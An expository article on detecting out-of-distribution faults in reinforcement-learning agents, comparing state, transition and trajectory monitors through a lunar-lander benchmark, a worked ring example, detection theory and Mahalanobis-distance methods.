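# Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement-learning agents: how state, transition and trajectory monitors differ

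## What a monitor can observe and what can change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training covers a limited range of conditions, often inside a simulator, and deployment can fall outside that range, for example when a sensor fails, a motor sticks, or a heavier load changes how the machine moves. Ordinary training does not teach an agent to recognise such changes, so it keeps choosing actions as if conditions were normal.

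Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to catch such cases. Engineers fit a monitor, or detector, on clean data, meaning records of the trained agent acting in the unchanged environment. During deployment, the monitor gives each time step an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A self-driving car might then pull over, or a human might take the controls. A state monitor scores each observed state by itself. A transition monitor scores how well the next state fits the current state and, usually, the action. A trajectory monitor scores a window of steps or the whole history. Where a fault enters the agent's interaction with its environment determines which of these monitors can catch it.

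### The loop and its record

LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad, is an example of this loop. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses it to compare monitors. The state at step t, written sₜ, is a list of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent picks one of four actions, aₜ: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The environment returns a reward rₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. The designer chooses the reward rule, which might add points for a slow, upright descent and deduct them for a crash.

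Each step of the cycle depends on two probabilities. The policy π(a | s) gives the chance that the agent chooses action a in state s. Mittag and colleagues trained their policy for 210,000 steps and then froze it, so the agent does not learn while the monitors run. The transition probability P(s' | s, a) gives the chance that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s. P depends on gravity, the mass of the craft and the thrust of its engines. Together with the states, the actions and the reward rule, P makes up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

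A trajectory records the state, action, reward and next state at every step of one episode, up to 500 steps for the lander. The monitor works from this record and cannot query the simulator, so it cannot observe gravity. It has the altimeter's reading but not the true altitude, and it has the action the policy commanded, which the engine may not have carried out.

*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) calls this the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, the monitor can also read the activations of the agent's neural network, but a robot's manufacturer may refuse to expose them. Müller and colleagues expect deployed agents to run without rewards, because computing them can require human judgement or costly equipment, so a monitor could not use rewards either. They also explain that engineers fit monitors only on data from normal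 operation because it is easy to record, while examples of failure are too scarce and incomplete to train an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart.

### Where a fault enters

Multiplying the pieces together gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

p(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here μ is the distribution of start states and ∏ₜ is the product over all steps. This version leaves out rewards and assumes healthy hardware: the agent sees the true state and the engines obey. Without those simplifications the product has three more factors. O(oₜ | sₜ) is the chance that the sensors report oₜ when the true state is sₜ. F(ãₜ | aₜ) is the chance that the machine executes ãₜ when the policy commands aₜ. ρ(rₜ | sₜ, ãₜ) is the chance of reward rₜ. The full history, hidden parts included, then has probability

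p(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ₜ O(oₜ | sₜ) × π(aₜ | oₜ) × F(ãₜ | aₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, ãₜ) × ρ(rₜ | sₜ, ãₜ)

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a very similar list: start state, observation mechanism, policy implementation, transition dynamics and reward mechanism. "Policy implementation" is their term for whatever produces the actions, as opposed to the policy that learning optimises, and a sticking motor fits most naturally there. They treat a change in one of these components as the source of a shift, and everything else that people measure, such as odd trajectories, unusual states and falling returns, as its effects.

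| What changes | Factor | Example in the lander | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | μ | Release at an extreme tilt | Unfamiliar states, normal transitions |
| Sensor | O | Altimeter drops to zero | Readings that clash with each other or with earlier readings |
| Actuator | F | Main engine ignores half its commands | Next states that do not fit the commanded actions |
| Physics | P | Gravity rises | Next states that do not fit the current state and action |
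| Reward | ρ | Crashes stop costing points | Changed rewards only |

The actuator row depends on whether the log records commanded or executed actions. Suppose the main engine fires on only half of its commands. The physics is unchanged, but in a log of commands, "fire main engine" leads half the time to the state that normally follows "do nothing". The transition probability for that command becomes ½ P(s' | s, main) + ½ P(s' | s, nothing), and the log alone may not be enough to distinguish a faulty engine from changed physics. If the log held executed actions instead, every transition would look normal and the fault would appear as an unusual choice of actions.

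A sensor fault can also disrupt the observed transitions without changing P. If the altimeter reading jumps upwards while the velocity reading shows a steady descent, successive observations are inconsistent, even though the craft moved as physics requires. The policy then acts on the false height and brakes too late, so the true trajectory changes as well.

Changing the reward does not change how the lander flies, because a frozen policy does not take rewards as input. So no monitor of states or actions can detect the change.

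The product form also shows why pooling evidence over time helps. Suppose only P changes, to some P'. Dividing the probability of a trajectory under the faulty process by its probability under the clean one cancels every other factor and leaves the product of P'(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, ãₜ) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, ãₜ) over the steps. If each step's ratio is 1.05, too small to notice in a single transition, the trajectory is about 131 times as likely under the faulty process after a hundred steps. But computing these ratios requires P', which depends on a fault that is not known in advance.

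### Why methods for images do not carry over directly

Much of the work on OOD detection concerns image classifiers, whose outputs don't affect the next image they receive, whereas an agent's actions influence its next input. Müller and colleagues give the example of an agent that drives over a shelf because the shelf has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. One small change has led to a series of situations that training never covered, most of them caused by the agent's own actions.

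This breaks several assumptions from image work. A state that raises an alarm may be a delayed effect of a fault, since a weak side engine can take many steps to produce a visible tilt. Successive states are also correlated, so five hundred of them can't be treated as five hundred independent samples. Scores also change during a normal flight, which begins high and fast and ends at rest. A monitor whose score always rises late in the episode will appear to detect any fault that starts midway, unless the tester compares its scores with those of a fault-free twin flight at the same time steps (a matched-time comparison).

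Müller and colleagues complained that most RL detectors up to 2022 ignored all this and treated the agent merely as a source of data. One study they describe added noise to observations, or swapped in observations from another environment, and scored each observation separately. Another turned the images upside down. A standard vision model could very likely have detected such changes. Later benchmarks partly address this complaint by altering the physics or jamming an actuator while the agent runs. But these faults are still written by hand, and Müller and colleagues had asked for anomalies too complex for a designer to anticipate.

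### Rival definitions of "out-of-distribution"

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when the process that produced them differs from the one that produced the training data. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) found no consensus in earlier work about which process that is, and they separated two cases. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. In environment-based OOD execution, the transition function differs from the one in training.

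Unfamiliar states and changed dynamics can occur separately. A lander that starts at an extreme tilt under normal gravity is in an unfamiliar state, but its transitions still follow the original dynamics P. Slightly stronger gravity changes P, even if the lander hovers at a familiar height and its states all look familiar.

Prashant and colleagues define a transition as OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. A monitor cannot apply this definition directly, because it observes only one next state and not the probability of reaching it. If gravity is slightly stronger in deployment, for example, most single next states would have been quite plausible under the old gravity too. A one-step monitor can therefore at most test whether the observed next state was unlikely in training.

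Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give the widest definition in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, counting a deployment as OOD when any component of the agent–environment loop differs from the training setup. This covers changes to sensors and actuators as well as physics, including changes too small to matter. Müller and colleagues warn against assuming that every anomaly is dangerous.

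*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that trained by day and works at night for a sensory anomaly, and a change in the friction of a vehicle's tyres for a semantic one. The same random noise can cause either kind, depending on where it enters. In one setup, Nasvytis and colleagues add noise to what the agent sees after the environment has computed the next state, which is a sensory anomaly. In another, they add noise to the state before the environment computes the next one, which changes where the system goes and is therefore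 a semantic anomaly.

They chose the terms partly because Haider and colleagues had reserved "OOD" for changed dynamics, which left sensor faults without a name. Real events often involve both. In their example, a car drives into a hailstorm, and ice corrupts the camera images and makes the road slippery. They call detecting either kind generalised OOD detection. In their scheme, a stuck actuator is semantic if a in P(s' | s, a) is the commanded action.

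In offline RL, where agents train on a fixed dataset, "OOD" instead refers to actions missing from the dataset. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents tend to overestimate the value of these actions.

### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

A monitor gives each time step a score, which is higher when the step looks more anomalous, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2.0, for example, a score of 2.3 raises an alarm. If 95 out of 100 clean scores lie at or below that threshold, about 5% of clean steps will still exceed it, or about 25 steps in a clean 500-step flight.

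AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate anomalous from clean data without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous score exceeds a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With clean scores of 1, 2 and 3 and anomalous scores of 2.5 and 4, the anomalous score is higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that an operator cannot tell from a good AUROC when to raise the alarm.

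The false-positive rate at 95% true positives is the fraction of clean scores above the highest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalous scores. If that threshold is 1.5 and 30 out of 100 clean scores lie above it, the rate is 0.30. A monitor that scores at random gets about 0.95. Finding this threshold requires labelled faults, so the measure can be used to evaluate a monitor in tests but not to set its alarm threshold in deployment.

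Detection delay is the number of steps from when the fault starts to the first alarm. If the fault starts at step 166 and the first alarm comes at step 190, the delay is 24 steps. If no alarm comes, the lander benchmark records the remaining 334 steps as the delay. Delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero.

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that guarantees a limit on the chance of a false alarm. The engineer ranks a set of clean scores that were not used to fit the monitor. If a new clean score is exchangeable with them, meaning that shuffling the whole collection would not change its probabilities, the new score is equally likely to land at any rank. For example, if there are 99 clean scores and the threshold is the 95th smallest, only the top five of the new score's 100 possible ranks lie above the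 threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee does not limit how many faults the monitor misses.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption in RL. Steps within one flight violate it, because early states differ systematically from late ones and neighbouring states resemble each other. Whole flights come closer to satisfying it if their start states are drawn independently from the same distribution. An engineer can take the highest score from each of 19 clean flights and set the threshold to the largest of these scores. If the flights are exchangeable, the next clean flight has at most a 1 in 20 chance of raising any alarm, though a threshold that high may also miss weak faults.

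## Why the three kinds of monitor can disagree: a worked example

This example uses an invented agent whose probabilities can all be worked out by hand. The agent moves around a ring of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and starts in one chosen uniformly at random. At each step it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to command a move left or right. It moves in the commanded direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips, moving the opposite way. Cell 0 gives a reward of 1 and the other cells give 0. Because the coin is fair, the agent is equally likely to move left or right whatever the slip rate. It is also equally likely to be in any cell at any step.

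### Four changes to the ring

Suppose the agent moves to a new ring, identical to the old one except that its cells carry the numbers 5 to 9. Training contained none of these readings, so a state monitor can raise an alarm at the first step. A transition monitor may have learned that the agent moves one cell in the commanded direction nine times out of ten. If it applies this rule to the new cells, it predicts every move as well as before and its scores stay normal. To cover this gap, Mittag and colleagues built a separate monitor that scores how far the current state-action pair lies from the clean ones.

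Suppose the agent is back on the old ring and every position reading arrives three steps late, starting before the record begins. The log then pairs each command with a move caused by an earlier coin toss. The command and the move match only half the time, so apparent slips rise from 10% to 50%. The readings still trace a delayed but ordinary walk around the ring, so no monitor that uses only states can detect the delay, however many steps it covers. (If the delay began mid-record, the reading would once stay put or move two cells, which never happens on the clean ring.) Mittag and colleagues simulate this fault by replacing each recorded state with one from up to ten steps earlier and leaving the recorded actions unchanged. The fault proved hard to detect on LunarLander.

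A monitor that reads actions accumulates evidence of the delay. An apparent slip is 5 times as likely with late readings as without (0.5 / 0.1), and an obedient move is 5/9 times as likely (0.5 / 0.9). When readings are late, half the steps are of each type, so the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of ½ ln 5 + ½ ln(5/9) ≈ 0.51 nats per step. The likelihood ratio therefore typically grows by a factor of 5/3 per step and reaches about 27,000 after 20 steps.

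In a third version, the readings are on time and the slip rate stays at 10%, but the slips come in clusters. The next move slips with probability 0.7 after a slip and 1/30 after an obedient move. The overall slip rate p satisfies p = 0.7p + (1 − p)/30, which gives p = 0.1 as before. Each transition therefore has the same distribution as before, so a monitor that scores transitions one at a time cannot detect the change. But the share of consecutive pairs in which both moves slip rises from 1% (0.1 × 0.1) to 7% (0.1 × 0.7). To detect this, a monitor needs at least two consecutive transitions and their commands, because the states alone still form a fair random walk.

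Finally, the reward moves from cell 0 to cell 2. As with the lander, no monitor of states and actions can detect this. The rewards alone also look the same, because the agent visits cell 2 in the same pattern as it used to visit cell 0. A monitor has to read rewards and states together to detect the change.

| What the monitor reads | New ring | Late readings | Clustered slips | Moved reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
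| One state | Yes | No | No | No |
| A long run of states | Yes | No | No | No |
| One transition, scored by P(s' \| s, a) | No | Yes | No | No |
| A window of states and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same window with rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the distribution of scores can change, so a well-fitted monitor can do better than chance, though it may take a long time to raise an alarm.

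### Channels read and time pooled

The names "state", "transition" and "trajectory" monitor each combine two design choices: which channels the monitor reads, and how many steps it pools evidence over. The ring example shows that these choices are separate. To detect late readings, a monitor needs to read the actions as well as the states, and a longer run of states alone is not enough. To detect clustered slips, it needs to read the actions and pool evidence over more than one step.

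Pooling also helps when a single transition already carries some evidence. A monitor that raises an alarm at every slip flags half of all steps when readings are late and 10% of clean steps, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. A monitor that reads the same channels but raises an alarm only when it counts six or more slips in 20 steps flags 98% of windows with late readings and 1.1% of clean windows.

The clustered slips yield only 0.13 nats per step, so a monitor needs almost four times as many steps to gather the same amount of evidence as it would for late readings. When slips cluster, 39% of 20-step windows contain at least one pair of successive slips, compared with 16% of clean windows. The number of slips per window also gives some information. Its average stays at two, but its standard deviation rises from 1.3 to 2.8 because some windows now contain a whole cluster and many contain no slips.

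The ring exaggerates the value of reading actions because its agent chooses them by coin toss, so its position doesn't reveal them. A trained policy tends to choose the same action in the same state, so the states already reveal much about its actions. This is probably one reason why reading actions raised AUROC by only 0.010 in Mittag and colleagues' experiments, while averaging scores over 20 steps instead of one raised it by 0.040 at the middle fault severity.

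### Discarding data cannot add evidence

The average log-likelihood ratio has a general form, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the distribution of the record under clean conditions and Q is its distribution after the change, then

D(Q ‖ P) = Σₓ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x))

where the sum runs over all possible records x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now suppose a monitor keeps only some summary f(x) of the record, such as the states without the actions. The data processing inequality guarantees that the divergence between the two distributions of f(x) is no larger than D(Q ‖ P). A summary lumps different records together. If one of them points towards the fault and another points away from it, the monitor can no longer tell them apart.

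When readings arrive late, monitors that use less of the record gain less information. A monitor that uses all states and actions can compare each move with the command from three steps earlier, which the move matches nine times out of ten. It gains 0.88 nats of information per step. A monitor that only compares each move with the command logged beside it gains 0.51 nats, and one that ignores the actions gains nothing.

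No monitor can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the full record it monitors the same. For example, if the log also recorded the commands three steps late, each late move would again appear beside the command that caused it, and no monitor of the log could detect the delay.

The chain rule for divergence explains why a transition monitor can miss the new ring even though it reads the states. For a single transition,

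D(s, a, s') = D(s) + D(a | s) + D(s' | s, a)

where each conditional term is an average over the situations that arise after the change. On the new ring the first term is infinite, because the clean agent never visits cells 5 to 9. If the clean rules for commands and slips also hold there, the other two terms are zero. A monitor that scores only P(s' | s, a) measures only the last term. A monitor that fits a joint density to s, a and s' includes all three.

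Clean data do not define P(s' | s, a) for a state that never occurs in them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) make the equivalent point about image classifiers in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Whether a transition monitor reacts to the new ring therefore depends on how its model extrapolates. A lookup table with one row for each cell in the clean data has no row for cell 7, and a neural network might predict almost anything there.

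A joint density does not guarantee success either when a model has to estimate it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of density model on photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error and show that a small error is enough. Suppose a million clean images are equally likely, and 10,000 other images never occur. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of its probability evenly to those 10,000 gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each clean image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. It therefore ranks every impossible image above every clean one. Its average log-likelihood on clean data is only 0.01 nats below a perfect model's, so an engineer who checked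 it on clean data alone would hardly notice the error.

They also trained a density model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 0.097, far worse than chance. When they also trained it to give the digits low probability, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this method needs examples of the anomaly in advance.

### The case against always modelling the whole trajectory

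Modelling whole trajectories with every channel included can make a monitor worse, even though discarding data never adds evidence. That inequality assumes the distributions are known exactly, but a real monitor has to estimate the clean distribution from limited data, which is harder for a richer record.

A single transition on the ring has 20 possible values because there are five cells, two commands and two outcomes. Each further step multiplies the number by four, so ten steps allow about 5.2 million records and 20 steps about 5.5 trillion. In real systems, training data covers an even smaller share of the possible records. Mittag and colleagues fit their LunarLander monitors on 30 clean flights of at most 500 steps each. These flights contain up to 15,000 transitions but at most 750 non-overlapping 20-step windows, and each window holds 160 state readings and 20 actions.

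Engineers can get around this by assuming some structure. If slips are independent, the slip rate alone describes the dynamics of a window of any length, and the monitor can add up its one-step scores. A monitor that assumes independence is less sensitive to whatever that assumption rules out, here the clusters. A monitor that also learns how the chance of a slip depends on the previous move detects the clusters properly and needs only two numbers to describe the slips, but an engineer would have to suspect that kind of dependence in advance.

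Pooling also delays the alarm. With late readings, the monitor that raises an alarm at every slip takes two steps on average. The one that requires six slips in 20 steps takes about 12 steps, or somewhat fewer if the window still contains slips from before the delay. Long windows can also miss short faults. If a fault causes three slips in a row and then disappears, the count for that window rises to about five on average, still below the threshold of six.

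### The best score depends on the change

If the clean distribution P and the changed distribution Q are both known, the best possible monitor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio Q(x) / P(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more faults. The best score depends on the fault because the ratio includes Q, which differs from one fault to another.

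On the ring, a single slip with obedient moves before and after it raises the score of the ideal monitor for late readings but lowers the score of the ideal monitor for clustered slips. The slip multiplies the likelihood ratio for late readings by 5. It multiplies the ratio for clustered slips by 1/3, because that fault makes a slip after an obedient move rarer, and the obedient move that follows multiplies the ratio by another 1/3.

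Zhang and colleagues prove the stronger result that every score is no better than chance at detecting some change in the input distribution. They consider a monitor that turns one input into one number and may use exact knowledge of the clean distribution, so the failure is not due to estimation error. Their only assumption is, roughly, that different inputs sometimes receive the same score. Shifting probability among inputs that share a score then changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. Any threshold therefore flags clean and changed inputs equally often, and the AUROC is 0.5.

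For example, suppose half of the moves from cell 0 on the ring slip and none from the other four cells do. One move in five starts in cell 0, so the overall slip rate is still 10%. The score −ln P(s' | s, a) is 2.30 for any slip and 0.11 for any other move, whatever the cell, so its distribution does not change. A score that also used the cell number would detect this fault but miss others. The proof also holds when the single input is a window of steps, so trajectory monitors have the same limitation.

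The theorem shows only that such changes exist. They may be contrived, and no broken sensor or motor may ever produce them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a detector should state which changes it is meant to catch.

They also prove that no monitor can be perfect when clean and changed data overlap, meaning that the changed process can produce inputs that the clean one could also have produced. Late readings overlap with clean data because ten slips in 20 steps, though very unlikely, can happen on the clean ring.

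When clean and anomalous data overlap, even a perfect model of clean data may not give the best monitor. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a trained image generator as the true clean distribution and photographs of celebrities as anomalies. Scores from the true distribution reached an AUROC of 0.96, while a smaller, deliberately undertrained model reached 0.98 because its errors happened to push the two sets of scores further apart. For monitors, too, accurate prediction of clean data does not by itself establish good detection.

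### What clean data alone can teach

These limits hold even for a monitor with perfect knowledge of clean behaviour. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study what an algorithm can learn from independent clean samples when it must then classify a mixture of clean and OOD data in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of clean and OOD distributions under consideration, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its family of classifiers can achieve as the clean sample grows.

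If every pair of clean and OOD distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any family of classifiers that offers more than one way to divide inputs into normal and anomalous. One obstacle is overlap. When the same input can come from either distribution, the best decision depends on how common faults are, which can't be learned from clean data. Fang and colleagues prove that one overlapping pair rules out learning if the family can achieve zero error on clean data and, perhaps with a different classifier, zero error on OOD data. A fault monitor has only one clean class, so a family meets this condition if it includes a classifier that labels everything normal and another that labels everything anomalous.

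Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even without overlap. This can happen when a family of classifiers has limited complexity (finite VC dimension), every input is flagged by at least one classifier in the family, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier may accept as normal. For standard fully connected neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The ring has finitely many inputs, but the lander does not, because its height and speed readings are continuous.

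They also show that if the clean data can come from only finitely many distributions, over a bounded range of inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each clean distribution, a single classifier must come close to the lowest achievable error on the clean data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, develop the theory for common evaluation measures and again find both impossible and learnable cases.

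Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Instead of requiring one sample size that suffices for every distribution under consideration (uniform learnability), they let the sample size depend on the distribution (non-uniform learnability). They prove that the absence of overlap between clean and OOD data is not enough even for non-uniform learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The absence of overlap is enough if the clean or the OOD data have a sufficiently smooth density, or if a gap of at least some known width τ separates the two. In both cases, a bound on the spread of the clean data makes detection uniformly learnable as well.

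For data with such a gap, their learning rule accepts a point as normal only if no possible OOD distribution consistent with the clean samples could have produced it. It therefore accepts every point within distance τ of a clean sample and flags the rest. On the ring, with τ = 0.5, a clean record that visits all five cells is enough for the rule to flag cells 5 to 9 without error. The same rule applied to windows of states and actions would not reliably detect late readings or clustered slips, because records with these faults overlap with clean ones, leaving no gap.

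## State monitors: distance from the training states

Garov and Chaudhuri's rule flags any point that lies more than a fixed distance from every clean sample. The same idea can be applied to an agent's observations, but a single fixed distance suits them badly because the readings come in different units and many are correlated. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to measure a state's distance from the clean ones. One of the earliest practical methods for RL used the agent's own uncertainty instead of distance.

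### The agent's uncertainty as a score

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) scores each state by the agent's epistemic uncertainty about its actions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so it should shrink as training goes on. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so training doesn't remove it. On the ring, for example, the agent can't learn to predict the next slip. A monitor needs to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, or it will raise alarms in states that are familiar but noisy.

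Sedlmeier and colleagues compared two families of estimates. Bootstrap methods train several estimators on different random samples of the agent's experience and measure how much they disagree. For example, five estimators might predict the future reward of an action in a familiar state as 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9 and 10.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. In a state none has learned about, they might predict 2, 14, 7, −3 and 10, with a standard deviation of about 6.

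Dropout methods need only one network. They run the same state through it many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measure the spread of the outputs. This takes less computation than training several estimators, but the spread may not reflect how much data the network was trained on. With a thousand times as many training examples of the same kind, the weights that minimise the average error hardly change, so the spread hardly changes either. Sedlmeier and colleagues cite earlier work by Osband and colleagues for this criticism of the basic method.

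Sedlmeier and colleagues expected better results from concrete dropout, which learns from the data how often to switch units off. It also failed, because its uncertainty did not decline over training and was not reliably higher for OOD states. The bootstrap methods passed both tests. The researchers left open whether dropout fails in sequential decision problems generally or only in the environments they had chosen.

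The same group turned the idea into a classifier in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The bootstrap uncertainty rose as conditions moved away from training and the agent's return (its total reward over an episode) fell. Concrete dropout again gave no usable results. Its uncertainty dropped sharply between two test configurations even though the return also dropped. These results held for every setting of the two methods that the group tried.

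Disagreement is still only indirect evidence that a state is unfamiliar. Five estimators with the same architecture can extrapolate in the same way and give the same wrong answer. Bootstrap methods also have to be in place while the agent trains, so they can't be added to an agent that is already trained.

### Mahalanobis distance in the agent's features

Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed a monitor that engineers can fit after training. Their *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presented a revised version, MDX.

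MDX first runs clean states through the agent's network and records its internal activations, a list of numbers f(s) called features. A frame from an Atari video game has more than 30,000 pixels, and most of their variation is irrelevant to play. The network has learned to condense the frame into the information it uses to choose an action. Because MDX reads these features, it is a white-box monitor in Müller and colleagues' terms.

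The second step sorts the features by the action the agent chose and fits one Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to each group. For action c, with N_c clean states, the fit consists of a mean and a covariance matrix:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σᵢ f(sᵢ)

Σ_c = (1/N_c) Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − μ_c)(f(sᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together.

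A single Gaussian fitted to all actions could score unusual states as normal. Suppose one feature clusters around −3 when the agent steers left and around +3 when it steers right, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. If both actions are equally common, the single Gaussian is centred at 0 and would score a state there as perfectly normal, even though clean states hardly ever occur there. With one Gaussian per action, the same state lies three standard deviations from both centres.

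The third step computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new state to each centre,

M_c²(s) = (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

and takes the smallest of these values as the anomaly score. With one feature, M_c is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, the inverse covariance matrix Σ_c⁻¹ also corrects for correlations, which is how the score can catch an odd combination of ordinary values.

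Take two features that happen to track the lander's height and its speed of descent, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation ρ between them is 0.9, because a craft high above the pad is usually falling fast. For features x and y, the formula becomes

M² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

A high, fast craft at (1.5, 1.5) scores 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.4, while a high but unusually slow craft at (1.5, −1.5) scores 8.55 / 0.19 = 45. The two states are equally far from the centre in straight-line distance, and neither coordinate is remarkable by itself, since about 13% of clean values lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. The second state scores higher because clean states lie close to the line y = x, with a standard deviation of only 0.32 at right angles to it, and the second state is 2.12 away from that line, or 6.7 standard deviations.

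### Choosing the threshold

If the features of each action are Gaussian, M² for a clean state follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. This is because correcting for the covariance turns k correlated features into k independent ones with variance 1, and M² is the sum of their squares. With two features, 95% of clean states score below 5.99. At that threshold, the fast craft passes and the slow one raises an alarm. Using the nearest centre cannot raise a clean state's score, so under these assumptions the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

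Irrelevant features make the monitor less sensitive. A fault that shifts one feature by three standard deviations adds 9 to the average score. With two features, the average rises from 2 to 11, well above the threshold. With 50 features, it rises from 50 to 59, which is still below the 95% threshold of 67.5, so the monitor misses most of the faulty states.

Using more features also requires more data. A covariance matrix for 50 features has 1,275 separate entries, and one for 512 features has 131,328. If an action occurs in fewer clean states than there are features, its covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Engineers can compress the features first or share one covariance matrix among all actions, but both lose some detail. They also need a finite list of actions to group the states by action, so they would have to divide a continuous steering angle into bins.

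The chi-squared threshold is accurate only to the extent that the features are Gaussian. Many networks set negative activations to zero, which gives features a long tail on one side. For a feature with an exponential distribution, a common shape of this kind, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean states flags 2.8%, and one meant to flag 0.1% flags 1.4%. The relative error is largest for the strict thresholds an operator would want to avoid constant false alarms.

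The 2024 revision adds a distribution-free version that replaces the Gaussian assumption with conformal calibration. The features can then follow any distribution, but the scores must still be exchangeable, and scores from successive steps of one flight are not.

### When the clean data are not clean

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also built a robust version for when the data used for fitting includes some abnormal states. Even a few such states can badly distort the fit. Suppose 99 values of a feature have mean 0 and variance 1, and the hundredth is a faulty reading of 50. The fitted mean moves to 0.5 and the fitted standard deviation rises to about 5.1. A new reading of 8 is eight standard deviations from the mean of the 99 clean values, but it now scores only 1.5.

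The robust version replaces the ordinary mean and covariance with estimates that resist such values. A standard method, the minimum covariance determinant, looks for the subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which is roughly the most tightly packed one. It then computes the mean and covariance from that subset. In the example, any tightly packed subset of 75 values leaves out the reading of 50.

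The method assumes that the clean data form one cluster. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *MinCovDet*, a widely used implementation, the algorithm is likely to fail on data with several clusters. Fitting each action separately helps, but the states in which the agent takes one action can still form more than one cluster. The lander might fire its main engine both to brake high above the ground and to soften the touchdown. If the braking states form the larger cluster and the method keeps only those, every touchdown could trigger a false alarm.

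### The Atari experiments

In 2021, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested their monitor mainly on Atari games, a standard set of test environments for RL. They used three kinds of abnormal state. Random outliers are observations with random noise added. Adversarial outliers contain small changes calculated to mislead the agent's network. OOD outliers are observations of a kind that the policy was never trained to handle. The experiments supported the method for all three, and the 2024 revision added tests on classical control tasks and autonomous driving.

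Accuracy on a test set depends on how common outliers are in it. If half of the states are outliers, accuracy is easy to interpret, because a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. But it is a poor guide to how far an alarm can be trusted in deployment, where outliers are rare. A monitor that catches 90% of outliers and wrongly flags 10% of clean states has 90% accuracy on the balanced test. If only one state in a thousand is an outlier, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is real.

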